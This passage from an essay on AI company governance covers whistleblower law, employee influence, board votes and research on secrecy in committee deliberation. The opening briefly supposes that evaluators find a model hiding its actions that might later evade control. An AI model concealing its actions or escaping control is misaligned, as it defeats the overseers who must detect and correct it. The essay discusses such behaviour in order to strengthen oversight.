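Her concern must also be serious enough. Under the definition reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The evaluator could argue that a model that hides its actions may later evade control, but she would find it hard to estimate how many people would die. According to the official digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, she needs only to believe in good faith that the danger exists, at least for an internal report.

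The company must then update her every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share such reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom she has accused of wrongdoing. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, refers to "the disclosures and responses" and does not mention summaries, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, says that directors receive summaries. Directors therefore have good grounds to ask for the evaluator's own words rather than a summary.

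The report may still reach the directors too late. If she files it on January 5, the company could under this rule release the model on February 20 and not tell the directors until March 31, almost six weeks later. A board could easily do better by asking to see any report about an unreleased model within a day or two.

The law also fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly, because it covers the developer's own officers and directors. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two members of OpenAI's safety committee best able to judge the evaluator's evidence, sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Anthropic's trustees are not directors either. Both companies can choose to pass the reports on to these people, but the law does not clearly require it.

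Even so, if the directors received the evaluator's written report and did nothing, stockholders could use it to show that the board had knowingly ignored a warning. They could probably obtain the report by inspecting the board's papers.

Receiving very few reports should not reassure directors, because employees may be afraid to use the hotline. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied hotline records from American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) and found that companies whose employees reported more problems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This is a correlation, but it suggests that frequent reporting is often a sign of trust.

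### Taking a concern to the authorities

The evaluator can also go directly to California's attorney general or a federal agency. When legislators were considering an earlier version of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that experts who warn of AI risks needed stronger protection, because AI models are complex and opaque and the government did little to oversee their development.

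The law protects her against retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists or that the company broke the law, which is a stricter test than good faith. This test also applies to internal reports, so she could use the anonymous channel properly, be identified anyway and have no legal protection. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who has represented former OpenAI employees, would prefer a good-faith standard throughout. That would be simpler for employees, most of whom cannot afford a lawyer's opinion on what counts as reasonable cause. It would also protect some people who are sincere but badly mistaken, though the harm from a mistaken confidential report to an official seems small.

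If the company punishes the employee for her report, she can sue, and a court can order the company to stop. Once she shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have acted the same way without the report. If she wins, she can recover her lawyers' fees. The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's publication rules, so the threat of a lawsuit is the more serious deterrent.

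The whistleblower protections in California's AI law have large gaps. They leave out contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. They also exclude risks from lawful federal activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this exclusion, arguing that lawful activity can also be catastrophic. An engineer who feared what the armed forces might lawfully do with a model would have little protection under this part of the law.

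It is also uncertain what the attorney general would do with her report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that he has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken a law. His staff would have to understand the evidence. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that his office announced it was hiring an AI expert. That would help, but the companies employ thousands of technical staff.

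| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees, but not contractors | Suspected breaches of any law, including SB 53 | Managers, or a public authority |
| SB 53's added protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Managers, the attorney general, or a federal authority |
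| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and directors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security flaws and serious dangers related to AI | Managers, federal agencies, or Congress |

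The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person who made it within three months what it has done. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. California's law doesn't offer this protection, so an engineer in San Francisco who goes to a journalist takes a much greater risk than a colleague in Paris might. The European AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Anyone can use it, but European employment law may not protect someone who works under an American contract.

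Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would let employees complain to the Labor Department and then go to court, and it would bar employers from using contracts to make them give up these rights. Congress has apparently not passed it.

Existing securities law fills a small part of the gap. Listed companies may not retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud on investors, so Anthropic's staff gained this protection when its shares began trading in November. If the company told investors that it always completed a certain safety test before releasing a model, an engineer who reported that it had skipped the test could also be reporting fraud on investors. OpenAI's staff have less protection because the company is not listed, though they can still take evidence of fraud to the SEC.

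These protections matter because employees often uncover misconduct and often suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers. SB 53 offers no reward, and there is no recovered money to share when a risk has not yet caused harm.

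### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, risking about $1.7 million of equity, most of his family's wealth.

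Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but it is also worrying if a chief executive does not know how his company silences its former staff. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

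The threat could work even though OpenAI never carried it out. A researcher with most of her savings in shares she cannot yet sell has to consider what the company might do to them. The agreements also weakened the board, because people who have just left are often the most willing to explain what is wrong.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many dangers from AI were not illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also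 asked companies not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had unlawfully discouraged staff from speaking to regulators, as The Washington Post reported. OpenAI said it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that his company had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

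SB 53 has since granted part of what the letter asked for. It gives some employees an anonymous route to the board and protects them if they report a danger that is not illegal. But it does not create an independent organisation to receive reports or protect employees who go public. The letter's last request, to let employees go public, was the most difficult for companies because an employee who misjudges a risk could publish instructions for causing the harm. The EU's rule shows that a law can allow employees to go public in narrow circumstances only.

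### What the companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, only after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy lets employees report concerns through managers, company lawyers or an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation, and confirms that they can go to government agencies without asking the company. When the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies in the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

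Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer that the company was not following the policy. They could report the officer's own conduct to a director. The officer had to update the board regularly on serious cases. Anthropic also promised that no agreement with staff would stop them from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that a non-disparagement clause existed.

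OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of misconduct, while Anthropic's was more specific about how a report on model safety reaches the board. Alphabet and Meta rely more on general codes of conduct, which were not written with dangerous models in mind. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

Any such policy should let a report reach a director without passing through someone who wants the model released. An executive who receives the report can reword it, delay it or try to work out who wrote it. To avoid this, the outside firm that runs the hotline could send a copy of every report directly to the safety committee.

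### Letters, resignations and a union drive

An employee acting alone can pass on information, but a large group can also make it hard for a board to stand by a decision. OpenAI's staff did this in 2023 when they threatened to leave for Microsoft. Other campaigns have had more mixed results.

Google's employees won the best-known early campaign. In 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that promise. Employees had no right to be consulted, so Google's leaders could make the change without them.

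The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the dropped promise and Google's contracts with the Israeli government, and that at least five had resigned. In 2024, Google had fired about 50 employees in the United States over sit-in protests against one of those contracts. A union can offer employees protection and a collective voice. But a British employer that the state compels to recognise a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so compelled recognition would not entitle DeepMind's staff to negotiate over military customers.

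In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in *Musk v. OpenAI* opposing the plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The next month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company attributed the decision to its talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, who could have blocked the plan, so the former employees probably made a modest difference at most. But they gave the officials an account of how the company had used its mission to recruit them, which few other critics could offer.

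The largest employee campaign of early 2026 involved staff at both Google and OpenAI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon almost immediately. Altman said it included similar limits, and within days, after criticism from users and staff, the company added stronger wording on domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March and said these questions had deserved more deliberation.

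The employees did not stop the deal, though they may have helped improve its terms. Their position was weaker than in 2023, when nearly the whole staff agreed, another employer had offered them all jobs, and their chief executive was on their side. In 2026 they were a small minority opposing their leaders. Employees would likely be in the same position in a dispute over safety, so they can probably do less than the 2023 revolt suggests.

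Signing a letter can also be risky. American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but its protection is much less certain when they object to a product or a customer. SpaceX fired several employees in 2022 after they circulated a letter criticising Elon Musk's public behaviour, and federal labour officials later accused the company of breaking the law.

### Anthropic's employee votes

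Anthropic has gone further than its competitors by giving employees other than the co-founders votes that come with the job, through Class E stock. The cover of its prospectus restricts these votes to "certain limited matters", but does not list them or state the majority each requires. Popular AI describes them as "specified protections". In September, Business Standard published a report that the employees would break ties on some corporate issues.

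Employees would vote if the nominating committee challenged the trust's choice for its designated board seat. On Mowshowitz's reading, they could also help the founders overrule the trust.

How hard it is to win a vote against the trust depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose 5,000 employees have one vote each and 3,000 of them vote. If the founders needed a majority of the votes cast, they would have to persuade 1,501 people. If they needed a majority of all employees, they would have to persuade 2,501, or about five-sixths of those voting. If they needed two-thirds of all employees, they would lose even if everyone who voted agreed with them. A high threshold protects the trust because employees who are unsure or afraid can help block the founders by not voting.

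Employees cannot use Class E to challenge the founders directly, because it carries no vote on general matters, and the founders can outvote any Class A shares that employees own. But Class E does let employees refuse to help the founders overrule the trust, and back the trust's candidate against a nominating committee that includes Daniela Amodei. This could be decisive in a crisis, but only if the trustees have already done something that the founders want to undo.

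Executives also choose the voters, because they hire and dismiss staff. If Anthropic doubled its staff in a year, half the voters would be people the present management had just recruited. An employee who resigned in protest and joined a competitor would lose her Class E stock, so those most unhappy with the company might have to choose between leaving and voting. A secret ballot would help, as would a rule letting the trustees put their case to staff before a vote. Without that rule, the chief executive could address every employee, but the trustees would have no easy way to reach them.

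### Employee directors in Germany and the Nordic countries

Several European countries go further and give employees seats on the board. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers, but the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, breaks ties. In German companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, staff fill a third of the seats. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland also require board seats for employees at smaller companies, but employees normally hold a minority of the seats.

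Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) found that investors valued German companies where employees had half the board seats 31% lower than companies where they had a third. The employee directors may not be the cause, because the rules that give employees half the seats apply to larger companies, which differ in many other ways.

A change in German law allowed a better test. Until 1994, even small stock corporations had to give employees a third of the board seats. The government then abolished this requirement for companies with fewer than 500 employees that incorporated after August 10 of that year. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared companies formed shortly before and after that date, and used limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to allow for other trends. The companies with employee directors had roughly 40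 to 50% more fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery, although economists had feared that owners would invest less if workers could demand a share of the gains. These companies also outsourced less, and the study found no clear effect on wages or profits.

The Nordic evidence is similar, though the effects are smaller. In 1991 Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on the board or another management body. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies above and below the threshold, before and after the change, in *Voice at Work* (2021). Productivity and companies' chances of survival rose slightly, and workers were no less likely to quit. Interviews suggested that the representatives mainly helped workers and management share information. In Norway, Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that people earned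 more at companies with employee directors because those companies tended to be larger and unionised, and that the directors themselves made little or no difference to pay.

These studies are good evidence that employee directors don't ruin companies. They also suggest that the main benefit is better information, which is what outside directors on a safety committee most lack. But they measured wages, investment and company survival, and an employee director who protects jobs well may be no better than anyone else at stopping a dangerous product.

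Employee directors can fail to expose wrongdoing, as they did at Volkswagen. Employees held half the seats on its supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. Earlier, managers had secretly paid the head of the company's works council almost €2 million in bonuses. Most of the employee directors probably knew nothing about the software, but they also had little reason to look for a problem that could lead to job losses among the workers they represented.

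For an AI company, the number of seats matters as much as who fills them. If Anthropic added two employee directors to its current seven, the trust's four directors would no longer be a majority and would need at least one employee director's vote to dismiss the chief executive. If employees instead took two of the three seats that the founders fill, the trust would keep its majority, but the founders would lose most of their influence on the board and are unlikely to agree to the change.

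### Can employees speak for the public?

Employees who own shares have a reason to keep quiet about problems. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found that American companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that those that gave more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. An AI engineer with $10 million of stock would lose $1 million if delaying a model cut the share price by a tenth.

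However, the effect depends on whether an employee can sell her shares. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* predicted that the listing could make real millionaires or billionaires of tens or even hundreds of employees who were so only on paper. Someone who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign, and the company can no longer threaten to take those shares back. Kokotajlo was much more exposed, because OpenAI controlled whether he could keep his equity or ever sell it. Companies could reduce the conflict of interest by letting employees sell regularly, whatever they have said about the company.

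Employees also depend on executives for promotion, interesting work and access to the best models. Employee directors do too, and are even more dependent if the chief executive can move them to another team. German law protects employees from being penalised for their work on supervisory boards. An AI company could promise the same protection in its bylaws or, better, in a contract that the employee can enforce.

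The hardest objection to answer is that employees do not represent the public. AI developers' staff are unusually well paid, mostly technical and concentrated in a few cities. They chose to build this technology, so they are likely to think the risks are worth taking, or at least that their own company should take them. On military contracts, some members of the public would side with the staff and others with the government. An employee vote therefore can't show that the public consents to a risk.

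This objection is much stronger against giving employees the final decision than against listening to them. An evaluator who has read the forty transcripts can usefully tell directors what is in them, even if her politics and wealth are unlike most people's. Letting employees block a change that would weaken a safeguard, as Class E appears to do, also makes sense, because the worst they can usually do is keep the present arrangement. Giving them a majority on the board, however, would mostly replace one small group with a stake in the outcome with a larger one.

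### When AI does the research

Employees have this influence partly because the company needs them. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the plan works, a mass resignation will frighten directors less. OpenAI could have collapsed in 2023 if 700 people had left. If AI systems did nine-tenths of a company's research and carried on after the staff left, the company might lose a few months of progress and then recover.

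Automation might instead give a few employees more influence. If the remaining tenth of the work still needs people to choose the experiments, check the results or keep the data centres running, those people could stop everything. They could organise more easily than 700 people, but executives could also more easily pick them for loyalty, pay them enough to stay, or replace them one at a time.

If AI agents replace employees, fewer people will be in a position to witness wrongdoing, which could be more serious than employees' loss of bargaining power. Employees can report suspicious test transcripts only if someone reads them. If AI agents run the tests and write the summaries, nobody outside a small circle of managers may see the evidence. Whistleblower laws would not help in that case, because the employees they protect would not know of anything to report.

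Employees could respond by using their bargaining power, while they still have it, to gain legal rights such as votes, which count even if the company no longer needs their work. But Class E would become less useful if Anthropic's staff shrank to a few hundred people chosen by its executives. Anthropic could limit this by letting long-serving employees keep their votes after they leave and by requiring their consent to any change in the rules.

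A company could also require named people to read the raw results of important safety tests and report to the board's safety committee. This would be slow, and the readers might come to approve whatever the AI systems recommended. The company could have its AI agents send serious findings to the committee as well, but the committee would then depend on systems that management had trained and could retrain.

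Outside evaluators who work inside the company may serve better than some of these witnesses, since they would not depend on it for promotion. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to accept such evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry. They would need the same legal protection as staff. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 gives organisations that evaluate models no protection against retaliation, so a developer could respond to an unwelcome report by cancelling the evaluator's access.

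## What secrecy and publicity do to a board's deliberation

Employees and outside evaluators can give a board good information about a model, but the directors still have to tell one another what they conclude from it. A director who thinks the model is unsafe may keep quiet because strangers will read her words, or because nobody outside the room will know that she spoke up. Philosophers have argued over these two dangers for more than two centuries. Economists have since modelled them, and researchers have measured them in central banks, assemblies and ordinary companies.

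### The case for an audience

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in the 1790s that an assembly should normally debate in public, because its members would be less likely to neglect or abuse their duties if the public could judge them. He answered critics who said that most people knew too little to judge by arguing that people would judge their rulers anyway, and would do it better with more information. He accepted a few exceptions, such as debates that would help an enemy.

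Bentham assumed that members of an assembly have something to fear from the public's judgement. Unlike members of parliament, the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees cannot be voted out by the public, so publicity would mainly threaten their reputations.

In 1795, Immanuel Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. Applying this test does not require a real audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that a principle can pass the test and still be wrong, and that the test allows some secrecy about particular actions. Police cannot announce the date of a raid on a gang, but they can openly defend the rule that lets them raid without warning. Similarly, a safety committee could openly defend keeping a security flaw secret until engineers had fixed it, but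 it could hardly announce a policy of ignoring its testers whenever a rival was about to launch.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, disagreed with Kant. He thought some acts might be right only if they stayed secret, because other people would copy them in the wrong circumstances, and that it was better to keep this doctrine fairly quiet too. A director might reason this way about breaking a safety rule once for what she considers an excellent reason, but outsiders could not distinguish her from a director who had a bad reason.

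The political theorist Jon Elster thought that an audience constrains even insincere speakers, an effect he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A director who wants to release a model because her shares will rise cannot say so in public, so she has to argue that the release is good for everyone. If that argument fits her own interests too neatly, listeners will see through it, so she has to concede something. She will also look dishonest if she drops a principle when it becomes inconvenient. If she says in March that a model is safe because outside testers approved it, she will find it harder in June to release one that they rejected.

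OpenAI's directors must already consider only the mission in safety decisions, so they have to give each other impartial reasons even in private. But people outside the board can't notice when those reasons change from one release to the next unless they hear them.

### The case for closed doors

The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 met in secret. James Madison said many years later that a public convention would never have adopted a constitution, because delegates would have felt obliged to defend the opinions they had first stated in public. The Independent Institute's *Nobody wants to be perfectly transparent* quotes a similar argument from the book *Secret Government* (2021), that secrecy makes compromise easier because citizens dislike representatives who change their positions and secrecy keeps them from finding out who did. Even Elster thought that the arguments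 in Philadelphia were better than those in the French assembly of 1789, which debated in front of a crowd.

Directors need the freedom to speak in private. It is much easier to tell four colleagues than the newspapers that last month's safeguards were a mistake. It is also easier in private to raise a worry before knowing whether it is justified, and such a worry may be the first sign of a real problem.

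Experts have a further reason to want privacy. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's concern that outsiders often lack the training to recognise good reasoning. Experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may replace their real reasons with ones that sound good, or choose whatever is easiest to justify. For example, a director might distrust a model because its mistakes remind her of an earlier system that went wrong. She would struggle to defend this in public, so she might approve the model because it passed a standard test.

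Simone Chambers argued in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that public and private settings harm reasoning differently. Speakers in public have to appeal to the common good, but they are tempted to flatter the audience and keep to slogans, which Chambers called "plebiscitory" reason. In private they question each other more seriously, but they can also settle matters by appealing to interests that only the people in the room share. If an AI board met in public, its directors might give speeches about benefiting humanity without asking how a model was tested. In private they might examine the tests closely and then approve the model because they all want the company to stay ahead.

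Chambers thought the second problem was less serious when the people deliberating represented varied interests. The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees may lack that variety because they choose their own colleagues.

In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys doubts that secrecy helps deliberation as much as its defenders think. Pitseys, who advised politicians during Belgium's constitutional negotiations of 2010 and 2011, argues that conformism, bargaining and poor information can appear in private too. He also thinks that the negotiators should not be the ones to decide whether secrecy improves their work. The same objection applies to a board that cites candour as a reason to publish nothing, since it is judging its own case.

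### When watching an expert makes her decisions worse

Economists have mostly studied people who want to look competent. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between seeing what an expert chose and seeing how well the choice turned out. In its model, seeing the outcome always helps, but seeing the choice as well can hurt.

In Prat's main example, with a safety director in place of his unnamed expert, half of all models are dangerous. Half of all directors are able, but nobody, including the directors, knows which. An able director always recognises a dangerous model, but if the model is safe, her impression is no better than a coin toss. Other directors' impressions are always coin tosses. Each director cares only about how likely outsiders think it is that she is able.

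Suppose outsiders learn only whether the director was right. Her best plan is then to follow her impression. Averaged over able and other directors, she will correctly judge 75% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones, or 62.5% overall.

Now suppose outsiders also see her recommendation and assume she reported her impression honestly. The table shows the probability they would assign to her being able.

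| Her recommendation | The model was dangerous | The model was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Release | 0 | 1/2 |

Recommending a halt never makes a director look less able, and it makes her look much more able if the model turns out to be dangerous, so she will recommend one even when she thinks the model is safe. Once every director does this, their recommendations are right only half the time, and outsiders can't tell which directors are able. If able directors were instead the ones who could always recognise a safe model, every director would recommend release.

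The problem disappears if able directors are good at recognising both kinds of model, which in this example requires them to recognise at least three-quarters of safe models. Directors would then follow their impressions even in public, and outsiders would learn more about them from their recommendations. Publicity does the most damage when one answer sounds much cleverer than the other.

Prat's concealed choice applies to each director's vote and advice, but not to the board's decision as a whole, since everyone can see whether a company has released a model. He also found that once outsiders can see an expert's choices, only the fear of failure keeps her honest. Publishing those choices is therefore more likely to make experts conform if outsiders seldom learn how things turned out. Outsiders often lack this feedback in AI safety. If a board halts a model, nobody may ever learn whether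 it was dangerous, and a release that carried a 1% risk of disaster will usually look fine afterwards.

Prat concluded that governments should generally not reveal a decision, or the intention to make it, before people can see its results. A safety board could not follow this advice fully, because outsiders would then learn of a dangerous release too late to object.

Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that letting outsiders see the results of decisions can also make those decisions worse, when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will cause a disaster. If outsiders reward her for being right, it is in her interest to approve the model, because she has a 90% chance of being right. But suppose the disaster would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. If the harm from the delay is 1, approving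 the model has an expected harm of 10, and halting it has an expected harm of only 0.9. To reward her for the better decision, outsiders would have to judge whether the risk was acceptable, which is much harder to see afterwards than whether anything went wrong.

### Why a committee shows a united front

Bauke Visser and Otto Swank argued in *On Committees of Experts* (2007) that able committee members tend to agree because they tend to see the situation correctly. Outsiders therefore take open disagreement as a sign that some members are not very able.

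Suppose two able directors are each right 90% of the time, and two weak directors are each right half the time. If they judge independently, the able pair will agree 82% of the time and the weak pair 50%. An outsider who starts out thinking a pair is equally likely to be able or weak should put the chance that it is able at 62% if the two directors agree and 26% if they disagree. The directors can avoid this loss of reputation by arguing in private and then announcing a single view.

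A united front doesn't have to harm the decision, since the members may have argued properly beforehand. But Visser and Swank found that the wish to look competent also affects what a committee chooses. Outsiders know that a committee would make an unconventional choice only if its members agreed the case was strong, so such a choice makes them look competent. At a company that normally releases its models on time, a committee could improve its reputation by occasionally halting a release when the evidence did not justify it.

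Publicity can also make people exaggerate their differences. Other models predict that experts who are unsure of their ability will follow the group, while those who know their ability may take contrary positions to show confidence. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that the effects of reputation depend heavily on what the audience knows, so these models cannot predict how a particular board would behave without facts about its members and the people watching them. The OpenAI board's near-silence in November 2023, for example, could be explained equally well by a wish to hide disagreements or a wish to protect an executive who had supplied evidence.

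### Five directors and a chair

Suppose five directors vote on whether a model is safe enough to release, and each judges correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are. The chance of exactly three being right is 30.9%, of exactly four 36.0%, and of all five 16.8%, so the board is right 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for a single director.

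If two directors copy the chair, the chair always has three votes and decides everything.

| Directors who copy the chair | How often the board is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| One | 78.4% |
| Two | 70.0% |

A five-member board in which two members copy the chair may still vote unanimously sometimes, but it is no more accurate than the chair alone. Its chance of making a mistake rises from 16.3% to 30%.

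Publicity could cause the copying. Suppose a new director disagrees with the chair. They are equally reliable, so she should think each of them has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that the company will publish her vote, and that her reputation will rise by 4 points if she is right, fall by 2 if she and the chair are both wrong, and fall by 10 if she is wrong and the chair is right. If she votes her own view, she loses 3 points on average. If she copies the chair, she gains 1 on average. She therefore copies the chair, as does a colleague in the same position.

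Secrecy could also lead a board member to copy the chair. If the company publishes nothing, she gets no outside credit for being right and no outside blame for being wrong. But the chair will help decide whether she keeps her seat, and opposing him would lose her some of his goodwill. Even if that loss is small, she does better by copying him. On a board whose members choose one another, the loss could be substantial.

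The board is right 70% of the time in both cases, but the remedies are opposite. Closing the meeting would help the director who fears public embarrassment, and publishing the votes could help the one who depends on the chair. An outsider cannot tell from a long series of unanimous votes which remedy the board needs.

The 83.7% figure is also optimistic, because directors who read the same summary tend to make the same mistakes. If management's summary misled all five directors in one vote out of ten, and they voted independently on the rest, the board would be right about 75% of the time. Changing what the board publishes would not correct a misleading summary.

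### The Federal Reserve before and after 1993

The best evidence on publicity comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. It has 19 members when full, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Its staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that only the minutes survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones, with a delay of five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected an audience.

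Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether he was right. They used a record of whether each member said aloud that they agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Members had disagreed far more often in discussion than in formal votes. After 1993 they became less willing to voice disagreement.

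This comparison cannot rule out other explanations, such as an economy that gave members less to argue about. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) addressed this problem by comparing members with each other. Newer members have more to prove, so if reputation matters, publicity should change their behaviour more than that of veterans at the same meeting. The study followed the 19 people serving in late 1993 over the four years before and the four years after the change, and used software to sort their remarks by topic.

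The table covers the part of each meeting where members discussed which policy to adopt. The last column compares a new member with one who had 20 more years of experience at the Federal Reserve.

| What members said | Average change after 1993 | Extra change among new members |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +29.9% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions | −29.4% | −52.1% |
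| Numbers | +44.6% | +77.8% |

Members gave longer speeches and argued with each other less. New members also kept to fewer topics and sounded more inclined to agree with Greenspan. But earlier in each meeting, when members reported on the economy, the new ones cited more data and raised more topics. Hansen and colleagues think the new members prepared harder because others would read what they said, and then avoided conflict in the policy discussion.

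To find out which effect was stronger, the three economists measured how well each member's topics predicted what colleagues talked about later. New members had more influence after 1993, including on Greenspan. The economists concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

That conclusion is less certain than the changes in speech. A member can influence what others talk about without being right, and neither study measured whether the committee set better interest rates. The evidence of conformity is also mixed. Hansen and colleagues found no clear difference between new members and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's original record of dissent instead of their own measure. The Federal Reserve also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. This could explain part of the average fall in statements,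 but it should have affected new members and veterans alike.

Members also had reasons other than publicity to agree. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the committee's decisions have historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's. Under Greenspan, votes were nearly unanimous both before and after publication. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of what the committee's discussions reveal about economic risk, explains that a vote reduces all the members' assessments to a single decision and can hide much of their disagreement. An AI board's 5–0 vote to release a model could similarly follow an hour of serious doubts or no discussion at all.

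The most useful lesson for an AI board is probably that people prepare differently when they expect others to read what they say. Outside directors may see only a summary of a safety test, so stronger reasons to read the full results could be valuable. But publicity can also lead members to ask fewer questions, which is more worrying for an AI board than it was for the Federal Reserve. Federal Reserve members had their own staff and forecasts, while an outside director who stops asking questions may have no other way to learn what the summary left out.

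Reputation may also matter less on these boards, because many of their members have already made their careers. Ben Bernanke, one of Anthropic's trustees, sat on the FOMC for more than a decade under the five-year rule. His reputation is already established, so publicity might not discipline or frighten him much. A younger specialist who hopes to work elsewhere in the AI industry has more at stake, and may be the only member who understands the test results.

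### Experiments with committees and legislators

Laboratory experiments can show whether publicity makes decisions worse, because the researcher knows the right answer. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, gave members of small committees private information of varying reliability and rewarded them for appearing well informed. They compared secrecy with publishing only the votes and with publishing both the votes and the discussion. Publicity made members worse at combining what they knew, in both discussion and voting, and the committees made more mistakes.

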